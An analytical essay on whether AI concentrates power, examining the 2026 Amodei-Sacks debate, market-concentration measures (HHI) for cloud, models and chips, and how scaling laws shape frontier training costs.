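# Does AI concentrate power, and is the cause the economics of scaling or regulation?

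## The claim that AI concentrates power, and what must be checked to judge it

Concentration of power in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a small number of companies or governments hold most of what it takes to build, run and control the most capable AI systems. Few companies work at that level today, and people in the industry disagree about why and about whether the number will stay small. One explanation is that each generation of models takes more computing work than the last, and few organisations can pay for it. Another is that safety rules only large companies can afford to follow would close a market that is otherwise open. The cause matters for policy because repealing rules will leave roughly the same few companies in place if the cause is cost, while adding rules will worsen the concentration if the cause is regulation.

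The complaint that regulation concentrates power goes back to at least 2023, when fast.ai published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against a proposal for government oversight of advanced models. It argued that a few entrenched companies would hold the full models while everyone else, including governments, got only a restricted service. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules or regulators for its own benefit. In February 2026, Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026) that Amodei, Anthropic's chief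 executive, was himself uneasy about how power in the industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

### The exchange of August 2026

That August, Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the fund Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself never addressed the remark. Baker's account is hearsay, and the argument that followed does not depend on it.

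Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* that an Anthropic researcher also denied the story, and that Baker thanked him and moved on to his broader complaint about Amodei's public stance. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Baker reasoned that if AI is dangerous, society has only two options. It can judge AI too dangerous to spread and leave it with a few companies and politicians, or judge it too dangerous to concentrate and spread it as widely as possible. He cited Mark Zuckerberg, who rejects the idea that "an extreme concentration of power" is the only safe path in his August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

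Amodei replied on X on Saturday 15 August, going by the date in Ma's report, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026). He called Baker's either/or "a false choice". On regulation, he wrote that the effect depends on the content of the rules, and that fair procedures can take power away from individuals, much as courts protect the vulnerable better than a mob does. He added that Anthropic tries to back rules that slow the leaders and spare the challengers. His example was SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, which exempts companies below a size threshold that he put at $500 million.

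The other part was about the technology. He wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power". He attributed this mostly to "the extreme implications of the scaling laws", and not at all to regulation. He thought open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, help somewhat, but shift the concentration of power towards whoever has the most chips. He took that to be roughly the leading developers and perhaps the hardware makers.

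Sacks replied on 17 August with nine points, which 高 (2026) set out in *分散还是集中？* ("Disperse or concentrate?") for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, saying that the critics oppose only rules that an industry uses to shut out competitors, not all regulation. He argued that a federal body that tests models before release would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and would handicap the United States against China. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". This is a good slogan, but it presents a rather crude choice. In *taxi driver*, a commentary on the exchange, mtslive observed that American policy treats firearms as too dangerous either to distribute or to centralize.

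Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, objected on different grounds. In TechFeed's summary, he likened AI to the printing press and the internet, which made people cleverer by widening access to knowledge, and argued that society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media. By November he was blunter, writing in a post that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). That accusation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's position in July. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that he asked for measures narrower than a ban, including tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments.

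Nearly everyone cited here has a financial or political stake in the outcome. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cited, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also the only leading developer that did not sign a July letter in favour of open weights. The signatories that 高 listed include Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, which have their own commercial interests. Baker and Sacks are investors, Sacks co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, and LeCun chairs the company AMI Labs. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and anyone can check an argument about costs or laws in the same way, whoever makes it.

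### Four claims

Amodei's sentence about structure, together with the worry behind it, contains several claims, and each could be true or false:

1. AI is concentrated: a few firms hold most of the market, or of the resources it needs.
2. The costs of AI are the cause.
3. Regulation is not the cause.
4. Concentration among firms becomes power over other people.

A reader could accept that costs have reduced the number of competitors and still doubt that this has harmed anyone outside the market. Another could think the market is competitive today but worry that the rules now under discussion would make it less so.

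Whether AI is concentrated depends partly on the layer of the industry, such as chip manufacture, chip design, cloud computing, models or applications. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, describes parts of this supply chain as monopolistic or oligopolistic, meaning that one firm or a few firms dominate them. Sacks, looking at models alone in August 2025, counted "5 major American companies vigorously competing" and called the situation "Goldilocks", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In May 2026, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026), he compared Anthropic's path to Standard Oil's and warned that a company with 80% of its market is in effect a monopoly. The market may have changed in those nine months, or he may have been counting rivals the first time and watching one firm's growth the second.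 Either way, the best-known critic of AI regulation also thinks that a single developer could come to dominate, which puts him closer to Amodei on this than their slogans suggest.

A developer first trains a model, adjusting its parameters on a very large body of data until it predicts well, and then runs it to answer queries. Compute means the computing work in both stages and the chips that do it. Training is a fixed cost because it is the same whether the model goes on to answer one query or a trillion. The marginal cost is the cost of answering one more query. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $1 billion and each answer costs 1 cent. A developer that sells 10 billion answers must earn 11 cents on each to cover its costs. A developer that sells 100 billion needs only 2 cents on each, so it can undercut the smaller seller with the same technology.

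Much of the training bill is also a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. It can resell its chips, but not a model that nobody wants, so entering the market is risky. Economists call a cost or obstacle a barrier to entry if it burdens newcomers more than established firms. Training bills and licences can both be barriers, which is one reason the economic and regulatory explanations are hard to separate.

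Films and textbooks also have fixed costs, yet plenty of studios and publishers survive. Amodei adds the scaling law, the measured regularity by which a model's error falls as a power of the compute, data and size used in training. If ten times the compute cuts the error by some proportion, cutting it by the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase, so a developer that wants steady improvement faces multiplying costs. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) says that AI systems are therefore growing bigger, in ever larger data centres, rather than becoming smaller and more dispersed as computers once did. The few parties that can afford such systems might then capture all the value the systems generate, and concentration could be the "default path".

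This argument has gaps, though. The scaling law is about prediction error. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities", which requires a further inference, as does moving from capabilities to profits. The same regularity is also somewhat reassuring for followers, since a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is only one such cut in error behind. How much that matters depends on how much more customers will pay for the best model than for the second best, and on how cheaply a follower can imitate the leader. Amodei argued neither point in his post. The scaling laws support his claim that costs will rise, but the rest of his argument needs evidence about the market.

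Amodei and Sacks may not contradict each other on regulation. Amodei claims that the technology tends to concentrate power by itself, while Sacks's charge is largely about what a federal testing regime would do once it existed. An industry could concentrate without any rules and then concentrate further under bad ones. Rules might also reduce concentration by holding back the leaders while others catch up, as Amodei says his own proposals would. A law's effect depends on its text and on how officials apply it, and Amodei's good intentions are no evidence either way.

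Moving from claims about firms to claims about people requires distinguishing market power from political power. Market power is the ability to hold prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. Political power is the ability to decide what other people may do, or to shape the public decisions that bind them. Amodei wrote of "power", which Kahn's report changed to "economic power". A monopolist of table salt could overcharge a whole country without gaining political power over anyone. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, thinks AI is more like railways, oil or electricity, which changed who could take part in economic life. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* goes further and treats the largest firms' position as a threat to public accountability. LeCun's worry is also relevant, because five developers could compete fiercely on price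 and still provide very similar advice.

The link between AI and concentrated power can be indirect. Britain's dependence on a few American suppliers gave the US government leverage, which the Trump administration used in June 2026 when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The British government has since begun to assess what losing frontier models would cost its economy, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarised.

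### Telling a cause from a companion

Training costs and regulation tend to grow together, because larger models cost more to train and also draw legislators' attention. Any chart of concentration over time would therefore show it rising alongside both. Timing, comparisons and counterfactuals can each help somewhat to separate their effects.

Timing is the easiest test to apply, because a cause has to come before its effect. Sacks counted five American competitors in August 2025, and California enacted SB 53 only that autumn, so its enactment cannot have cut the field to five. Kahn repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that, at the federal level, a San Francisco sandwich shop still had more rules to follow than OpenAI or Anthropic. But regulation could still have contributed, because companies also act on rules they expect, and older laws, such as copyright law, already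 applied to them. Timing cannot help judge a prediction about a testing agency that does not exist yet.

Comparing places with similar costs but different rules can help separate the effects of the two. Kahn noted that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, while Sacks expects China to refuse the kind of testing that Amodei wants. If both countries end up with a handful of frontier developers, their shared costs are a more likely cause than either country's rules. A similar comparison is possible between layers of the AI industry. Rules on testing frontier models apply to the developers of those models but don't apply to chip factories, so they cannot explain why few firms make advanced chips.

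Kahn compared industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety, labour and liability law, so regulation does not have to concentrate a market. But opening a restaurant costs far less than developing a frontier model, and the same paperwork could do more damage in a market that few can afford to enter. Kahn also wrote, without giving evidence, that regulation is not the main reason for concentration among carmakers. All such comparisons are weakened because the cases differ in more than one way. Chinese developers, for example, face American restrictions on the chips they can buy.

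Judging the cause requires knowing how much concentration would remain if the rules disappeared or the costs fell. A market without state rules would not necessarily be open. As mtslive argued, the leading developers would still have to make decisions about safety and release themselves, unsure how the public would react to a failure, and might turn out either more cautious or less. If compute became ten times cheaper, many more firms could train today's models, but the leaders might spend the saving on models that use ten times the compute, and competing at the frontier would cost as much as before. No one can test either change directly, so the best substitutes are economic models and the histories of other industries in which rules or costs changed.

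Scaling costs and regulation may both concentrate power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training costs leave room for only six developers and a testing regime then drives out two. Costs explain why there are six rather than hundreds, and the rules explain the drop from six to four. Which of them counts as "the driver" depends on whether the question is about all of the concentration or only the part that a legislature could undo next year. The same rule can also burden small firms more than large ones. A compliance bill of $20 million is a minor expense for a company that spends $10 billion on training, but it would put a start-up that has raised $15 million out of business. Such a rule would leave the present leaders in place and reduce the number of firms that might have challenged them later.

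Scaling costs and regulation can also reinforce each other. Sacks bases his case on the economist George Stigler's theory of capture, which holds that an industry with concentrated interests and ample money will out-organise a scattered public. If training costs have already reduced an industry to a few rich firms, those firms are well placed to obtain rules that suit them. Regulation would then cause some of the concentration, but the firms would have been able to obtain it because of the costs. In that case, Sacks would have to concede much of Amodei's structural claim, and Amodei would have to explain who will prevent companies from controlling the "rules of the road" that are meant to restrain them.

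## Measuring how concentrated the AI industry is

Whether a few firms hold most of AI depends on which layer of the industry one measures, how one defines the market, and what one counts.

Economists usually measure concentration in one of two ways. The four-firm share is the combined market share of the four largest sellers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share, and it ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny sellers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If the four largest firms hold 20% each, they add 1,600 points to the HHI. If one holds 65% and the other three hold 5% each, the four-firm share is still 80%, but they add 4,300 points.

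Cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet, is a convenient example because analysts publish market shares for many firms. The table uses the estimates in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) for a market worth $168 billion that quarter.

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | 2026 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
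| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | | 2% each | 12 |
| All others, about 1% or less each | | 22% | about 20 |

The last column adds up to an HHI of roughly 1,365, and the four-firm share is 65%. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, here about seven.

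American antitrust agencies use the HHI to decide which mergers deserve suspicion. According to PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, the draft of their 2023 guidelines says a merger can trigger a challenge if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by 100 points. ION Analytics gives the example of six equal firms becoming five, which raises the HHI from 1,667 to 2,000. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) reports that the guidelines lowered the threshold to its pre-2010 level. The second Trump administration kept the guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. The cloud market as a whole has an HHI below 1,800.

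### Models

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of what developers charge for running their AI models, reports an HHI of 4,558 in early 2023, 3,215 a year later, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026, a fall of 54.2% in three years. This is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to nearly five. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and the four-firm share from about 95% to 81%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The HHI fell by more than 1,300 points in the first year but only about 200 in the last, so the market seems more likely to settle at the equivalent of around five equal-sized firms than to spread out to dozens.

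Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" and infers that it is correcting itself and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent. The label comes from an older standard, which applied it to values from 1,500 to 2,500. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the 2026 value of 2,086 counts as highly concentrated, as does every earlier value in the series, although concentration fell a long way over the period.

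The evidence for the market shares behind these values is rather weak. Du collected current prices for 318 models, past prices for 62 milestones, and records of training costs, but none of these datasets records developers' sales. Du acknowledges that the lack of sales volumes required "proxy-based market share estimation", but the methods section does not explain the proxy, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's 34% is a share of revenue, usage or something else.

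The published numbers are at least consistent with each other. Shares of 34, 18, 16, 13, 10 and 9% give a four-firm share of 81% and an HHI of 2,086. If OpenAI's true share were 28% and its rivals' shares were proportionally larger, the HHI would be about 1,890. If OpenAI's share were 40% and its rivals' were proportionally smaller, it would be about 2,370. An error of that size would change how steep the decline looks, but the market would still be above the 1,800 threshold.

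Revenue is better documented, and OpenAI no longer leads on it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time"). Run rates, which extrapolate recent sales to a full year, show a similar gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's securities filing, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI some $30 billion lower. The HHI does not capture a change in which firm leads, because it stays the same when two firms swap market shares.

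Some of the gap comes from differences in how the firms count revenue. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, when a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% of it before 2026. 金融界 reports that the two firms still used different methods in the third quarter. If both used the same method, the gap would narrow by an amount that depends on how much each firm sells through its partners.

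How the market is defined affects measured concentration even more. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three firms, "maybe three and a half", at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at a given time. They argue that the frontier is only part of the market, since customers can also choose models from DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba's Qwen team that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI in August at $65 billion and just over $40 billion, and cited an estimate of almost $200 billion for all generative AI. If the market includes only those two firms, its HHI is about 5,300. In a $200 billion market, they hold roughly 33% and 20% and contribute about 1,450 points, and the total could be above or below 1,800, depending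 on how the other sellers divide the rest. The $200 billion estimate may also count some money twice, if it includes both an application's sales and what its maker pays for the underlying model.

Counting users puts OpenAI back in front. ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, according to Goldstein and Salib, and 金融界 reports more than 100 million paying ones. About 11,900 large customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, according to Sacra. A user count gives all these customers equal weight, even though the large ones brought in an average of more than $2 million each and the small ones around $230.

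Another possible measure is the number of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill their customers. Token counts come closer to measuring how much AI people use, but they can differ greatly from revenue because prices vary so much. Du found prices from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens. A developer that charges 10 cents must process a hundred times as many tokens as one that charges $10 to earn the same amount. Use of open-weight models is even harder to measure, because when a company runs one on its own machines, the model's developer earns nothing and has no record of the use.

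### Compute, chips and applications

Owning AI computing power is very different from using it. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Five American companies with very large data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Since Google has 25% and Meta about 10%, the five contribute at least 1,150 points to the HHI, however the other three divide their 36%.

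OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear among the owners because they rent nearly all their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. But they rank first and third among the leading users. The next table gives median estimates of computing power for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column compares them with a world total of 16 million working chips, a tentative estimate from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

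| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share among the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 4% |

The HHI is about 2,200 when only the five firms' chips are counted, but the same chips contribute about 325 points when measured as shares of the world's compute. The first figure is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because any market of five firms has an HHI of at least 2,000, which is above the threshold however the chips are divided. The estimates also have wide ranges, and Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

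Shares of the world's compute may not stay so low. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of operational compute at the end of 2025, and their supply was growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates that two firms with a 20% share would use about 80% within five years if their compute quadrupled each year while the world's total, including theirs, tripled. It offers this as a naive illustration, and there may not be enough money to buy that many chips.

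Cloud computing, by contrast, is becoming less concentrated. Amazon's share was 31% in the third quarter of 2024, according to ITPulse, and has since dropped to 26%, while Google's has grown. This is compatible with the growing concentration of AI chips, because the cloud market also includes a lot of ordinary storage and computing, and because Meta buys many AI chips but has no cloud business.

Chip design is more concentrated than any of these. Goldstein and Salib describe Nvidia's earlier position as a near-monopoly and treat Google's in-house chip, the TPU, as a challenge to it. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs account for almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, or about a fifth. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Huawei share the rest. Even if Nvidia had only 60% of the total, its share and Google's alone would give an HHI of about 4,000.

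Nvidia's share would look larger if measured in money, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, including Nvidia's profit margin, but has valued a TPU at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Counting only chips sold to outside buyers would make Nvidia's share look larger still, because it would omit every TPU that Google keeps for itself, even though those TPUs do work that Nvidia chips might otherwise have done.

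Comparable market shares don't yet exist for the newest kind of AI application, personal agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, notes that six large AI companies have released such agents since the middle of 2026. He expects the market to concentrate because Google, Microsoft and Meta can build agents into products that people already use, and he lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. This is a prediction, and a competitive market could also begin with six entrants in a few months.

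### Did the concentration come before the rules?

Binding rules for general-purpose AI are recent. China's rules on public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, the European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that autumn.

The cloud was concentrated long before any of these laws. Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google already had well over half of the market when it was less than a twentieth of its present size. By late 2020, five firms controlled almost 80% of the public cloud, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Nudges Up as Amazon and Microsoft Solidify Leadership*. The top five owners of AI chips held 63% of them in early 2024, after China's rules but well before the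 European and Californian ones. None of these laws limits how many chips an American company may buy.

By Du's estimates, the market for AI models was most concentrated in early 2023, before even the Chinese rules, and became less concentrated as rules arrived. The rules shouldn't get credit for that, because ChatGPT was only a few months old then, and the first successful seller in a new market nearly always starts with most of it.

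Anthropic's surge is harder to judge, because its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, just after California passed its law. But the law also covers OpenAI, so it doesn't explain well why Anthropic overtook OpenAI. A simpler explanation, which You and Bye suggest, is that both companies' coding agents became good enough late in 2025 to bring in far more paying work.

US controls on exports of advanced chips to China seem to have affected how concentrated the AI industry is. Epoch AI reports that after the United States tightened the controls in 2025, official Nvidia shipments to China paused and Huawei became the country's main source of AI computing power. China's share of world compute has also shrunk. The controls may therefore have spread chip design among more firms while concentrating compute among American owners. They are different from the safety rules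 that Sacks objects to, but they are a reason to think regulation may have contributed to the concentration.

### How the shares can mislead

Only about one in nine of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. Counting the free users makes OpenAI look dominant, though they bring in little money and can leave without cancelling anything. Revenue shares leave them out, but they are most of the users relevant to LeCun's worry about where people get their information.

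Leaving out China makes the market look more concentrated than it is. Removing DeepSeek's 13% from Du's shares for 2026 and scaling up the other firms' shares to total 100% raises the HHI from 2,086 to about 2,530. Sacks's count of five American companies also leaves out China. Estimates of Chinese compute are probably low, because they exclude smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. But a worldwide figure can understate concentration for customers whose government or employer forbids Chinese models, because they have fewer sellers to choose from.

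Some investors also compete with the companies they partly own. The cloud table lists Amazon and Anthropic separately, but Amazon owns Anthropic stock and raised its recorded value by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's compute. An investor gains when a company it partly owns wins a customer, so it has less reason to compete for that customer. Goldstein and Salib reply that the big technology companies do not control the developers they fund, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they collaborate. Treating Amazon and Anthropic as one firm would add 104 points to the cloud HHI, twice the product of their shares. Amazon's stock has no voting rights, so the right adjustment is probably between zero and 104 points.

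## Working out what a frontier model costs from the scaling laws

Amodei attributes the concentration of AI to the scaling laws, and he was one of the ten authors of the paper that made them famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured how well each model predicted the next token in text it had not seen. When compute was the limit, and the developer divided it well between model size and data, the results fitted a simple formula:

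L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. L is the loss, a measure of error that is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. Ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Cutting L by 1% takes 22% more compute, and halving it takes 2^20 times as much, just over a million.

The table shows the formula's results using the constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token.

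| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |

The loss falls by less at each step (0.29, 0.26, 0.23), while the probability rises by more. Both columns contain the same information, so whether the returns to compute are diminishing depends partly on the choice of measure.

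Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later formulas therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such a formula as a local fit to experiments and not as a universal theorem. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, combined a floor, L∞, with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

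L = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β

The Chinchilla study also changed the advice on how to spend a compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model, so that a budget ten times as large would go to a model with 5.4 times the parameters, trained on only 1.9 times the text. The Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. For a budget of 10^23 operations, the Kaplan formulas, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates them, give a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens. Training costs the same either way, but the smaller model needs only about an eighth of the computing to answer a query, so the revision also lowered the marginal cost.

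It is less clear how steep the curve is. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, list several estimates of α and β. With the original Chinchilla values, 0.34 and 0.28, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and removing half takes about 90 times the compute. With the values for one recent family of models, 0.18 and 0.23, the same tenfold increase removes about 21%, and removing half takes about 950 times. (These percentages apply only to the part of the loss above the floor, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 11%.)

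All these formulas describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for long reasoning at answer time and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. In the polemical preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) reports that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and made up the difference with later training. Grogan concludes that frontier capability no longer requires huge spending on pre-training. That may be right, but frontier models will still be expensive if developers spend the money elsewhere. Reinforcement learning is still a fixed cost, while reasoning at answer time adds to the marginal cost.

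### One curve, two readings

A developer can fit the scaling curve on small training runs, forecast the loss of a run a hundred times larger, and show investors the forecast before spending their money. Few research projects are so predictable. If more compute reliably yields a better model, whoever can raise the most capital has the advantage. Amodei's argument depends on this reading of the scaling laws.

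Grogan thinks the same curve works against the leaders, because each extra dollar improves a model less. Under the 2020 formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss about 12% higher, and a rival with half the compute has a loss less than 4% higher. Grogan puts the growth of frontier training compute at four to five times a year, so a rival with a tenth of the compute is about a year and a half behind.

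These percentages are the same at any scale, so a rival's spending has to rise in proportion to the leader's. When the leader spends $100 million on compute, a rival can stay within 12% by spending $10 million. When the leader spends $10 billion, the rival has to spend $1 billion. Diminishing returns let a rival stay close on a tenth of the leader's budget, but as that budget grows, fewer organisations can afford even second place.

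We can't tell from either reading what buyers will pay, because loss doesn't directly measure usefulness. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 97%. On a one-step task, few customers would notice the difference. On a 50-step task where any mistake means failure, the first model succeeds about 61% of the time and the second about 22%. A customer who wants emails summarised might pay nothing extra for the better model, while one who wants unsupervised work might find the weaker model worthless.

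Benchmark scores are ambiguous in the same way. Grogan argues that progress was flattening by GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That is only about 16 points above the score he gives for GPT-3, but the lower score, roughly 70%, belongs to GPT-3.5, a later model. GPT-3 scored about 44%, so GPT-4 improved on it by more than 40 points. Scores also can't exceed 100%, which limits how many points a model can gain, and GPT-4 still got fewer than half as many questions wrong as GPT-3.5.

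### From GPT-4's training run to a company's accounts

Estimates of what a model cost to train differ mostly in what they include. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's final training run at $40 million for hardware and energy, counting only the value the chips lost during the run because the owner can use them again. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, or 20 times as much. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on lost chip value and energy, which may be why Grogan quotes $60 million to $100 million for the same model.

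The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, once experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments are included. In the four projects they studied closely, research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost. If development took twice the compute of the final run and staff made up 40% of the total, GPT-4, whose final run cost $40 million, would have cost about $133 million to develop.

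Data is harder to price. Grogan argues that it gives leading developers little advantage because most of it comes from the public internet, but also notes that courts are still deciding whether developers may train on copyrighted work. If they have to buy licences, the payments would be another fixed cost, but one caused by copyright law.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grogan cites an estimate of about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, which fits that growth rate assuming the higher estimates of GPT-4's cost. Growth from there at the same pace would bring the cost to about $2.4 billion by the end of 2026. In April 2024, Amodei forecast $5 billion to $10 billion per run by 2025 or 2026. These three projections differ by up to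 a factor of ten.

Company accounts are firmer evidence, though they cover whole businesses rather than single models. The press reported OpenAI's audited figures for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

Anthropic's figures come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim results for 2026 are unaudited. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $1.16 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the first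 half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion and had revenue of $16.29 billion. This spending fell from about $2 per dollar of revenue to about 55 cents.

A business with large fixed costs shows this pattern when its sales grow quickly. More efficient software or a shift towards more expensive products would also produce it, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

For the third quarter, Sacra gives compute and infrastructure spending of $9.86 billion on revenue of $16.96 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so compute and infrastructure made up 56% of the total. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which leaves roughly $5.7 billion for staff, sales and everything else.

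Splitting the compute between training and serving takes more guesswork. The compute line covers more than serving customers, as Sacra warns, so it sets only an upper limit on the computing cost of serving. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of sales, of about 44% for the second quarter. That implies direct costs of about $6.5 billion, more than the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure. The estimate could still be right if direct costs include large items other than compute, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Otherwise, the estimated margin is too low.

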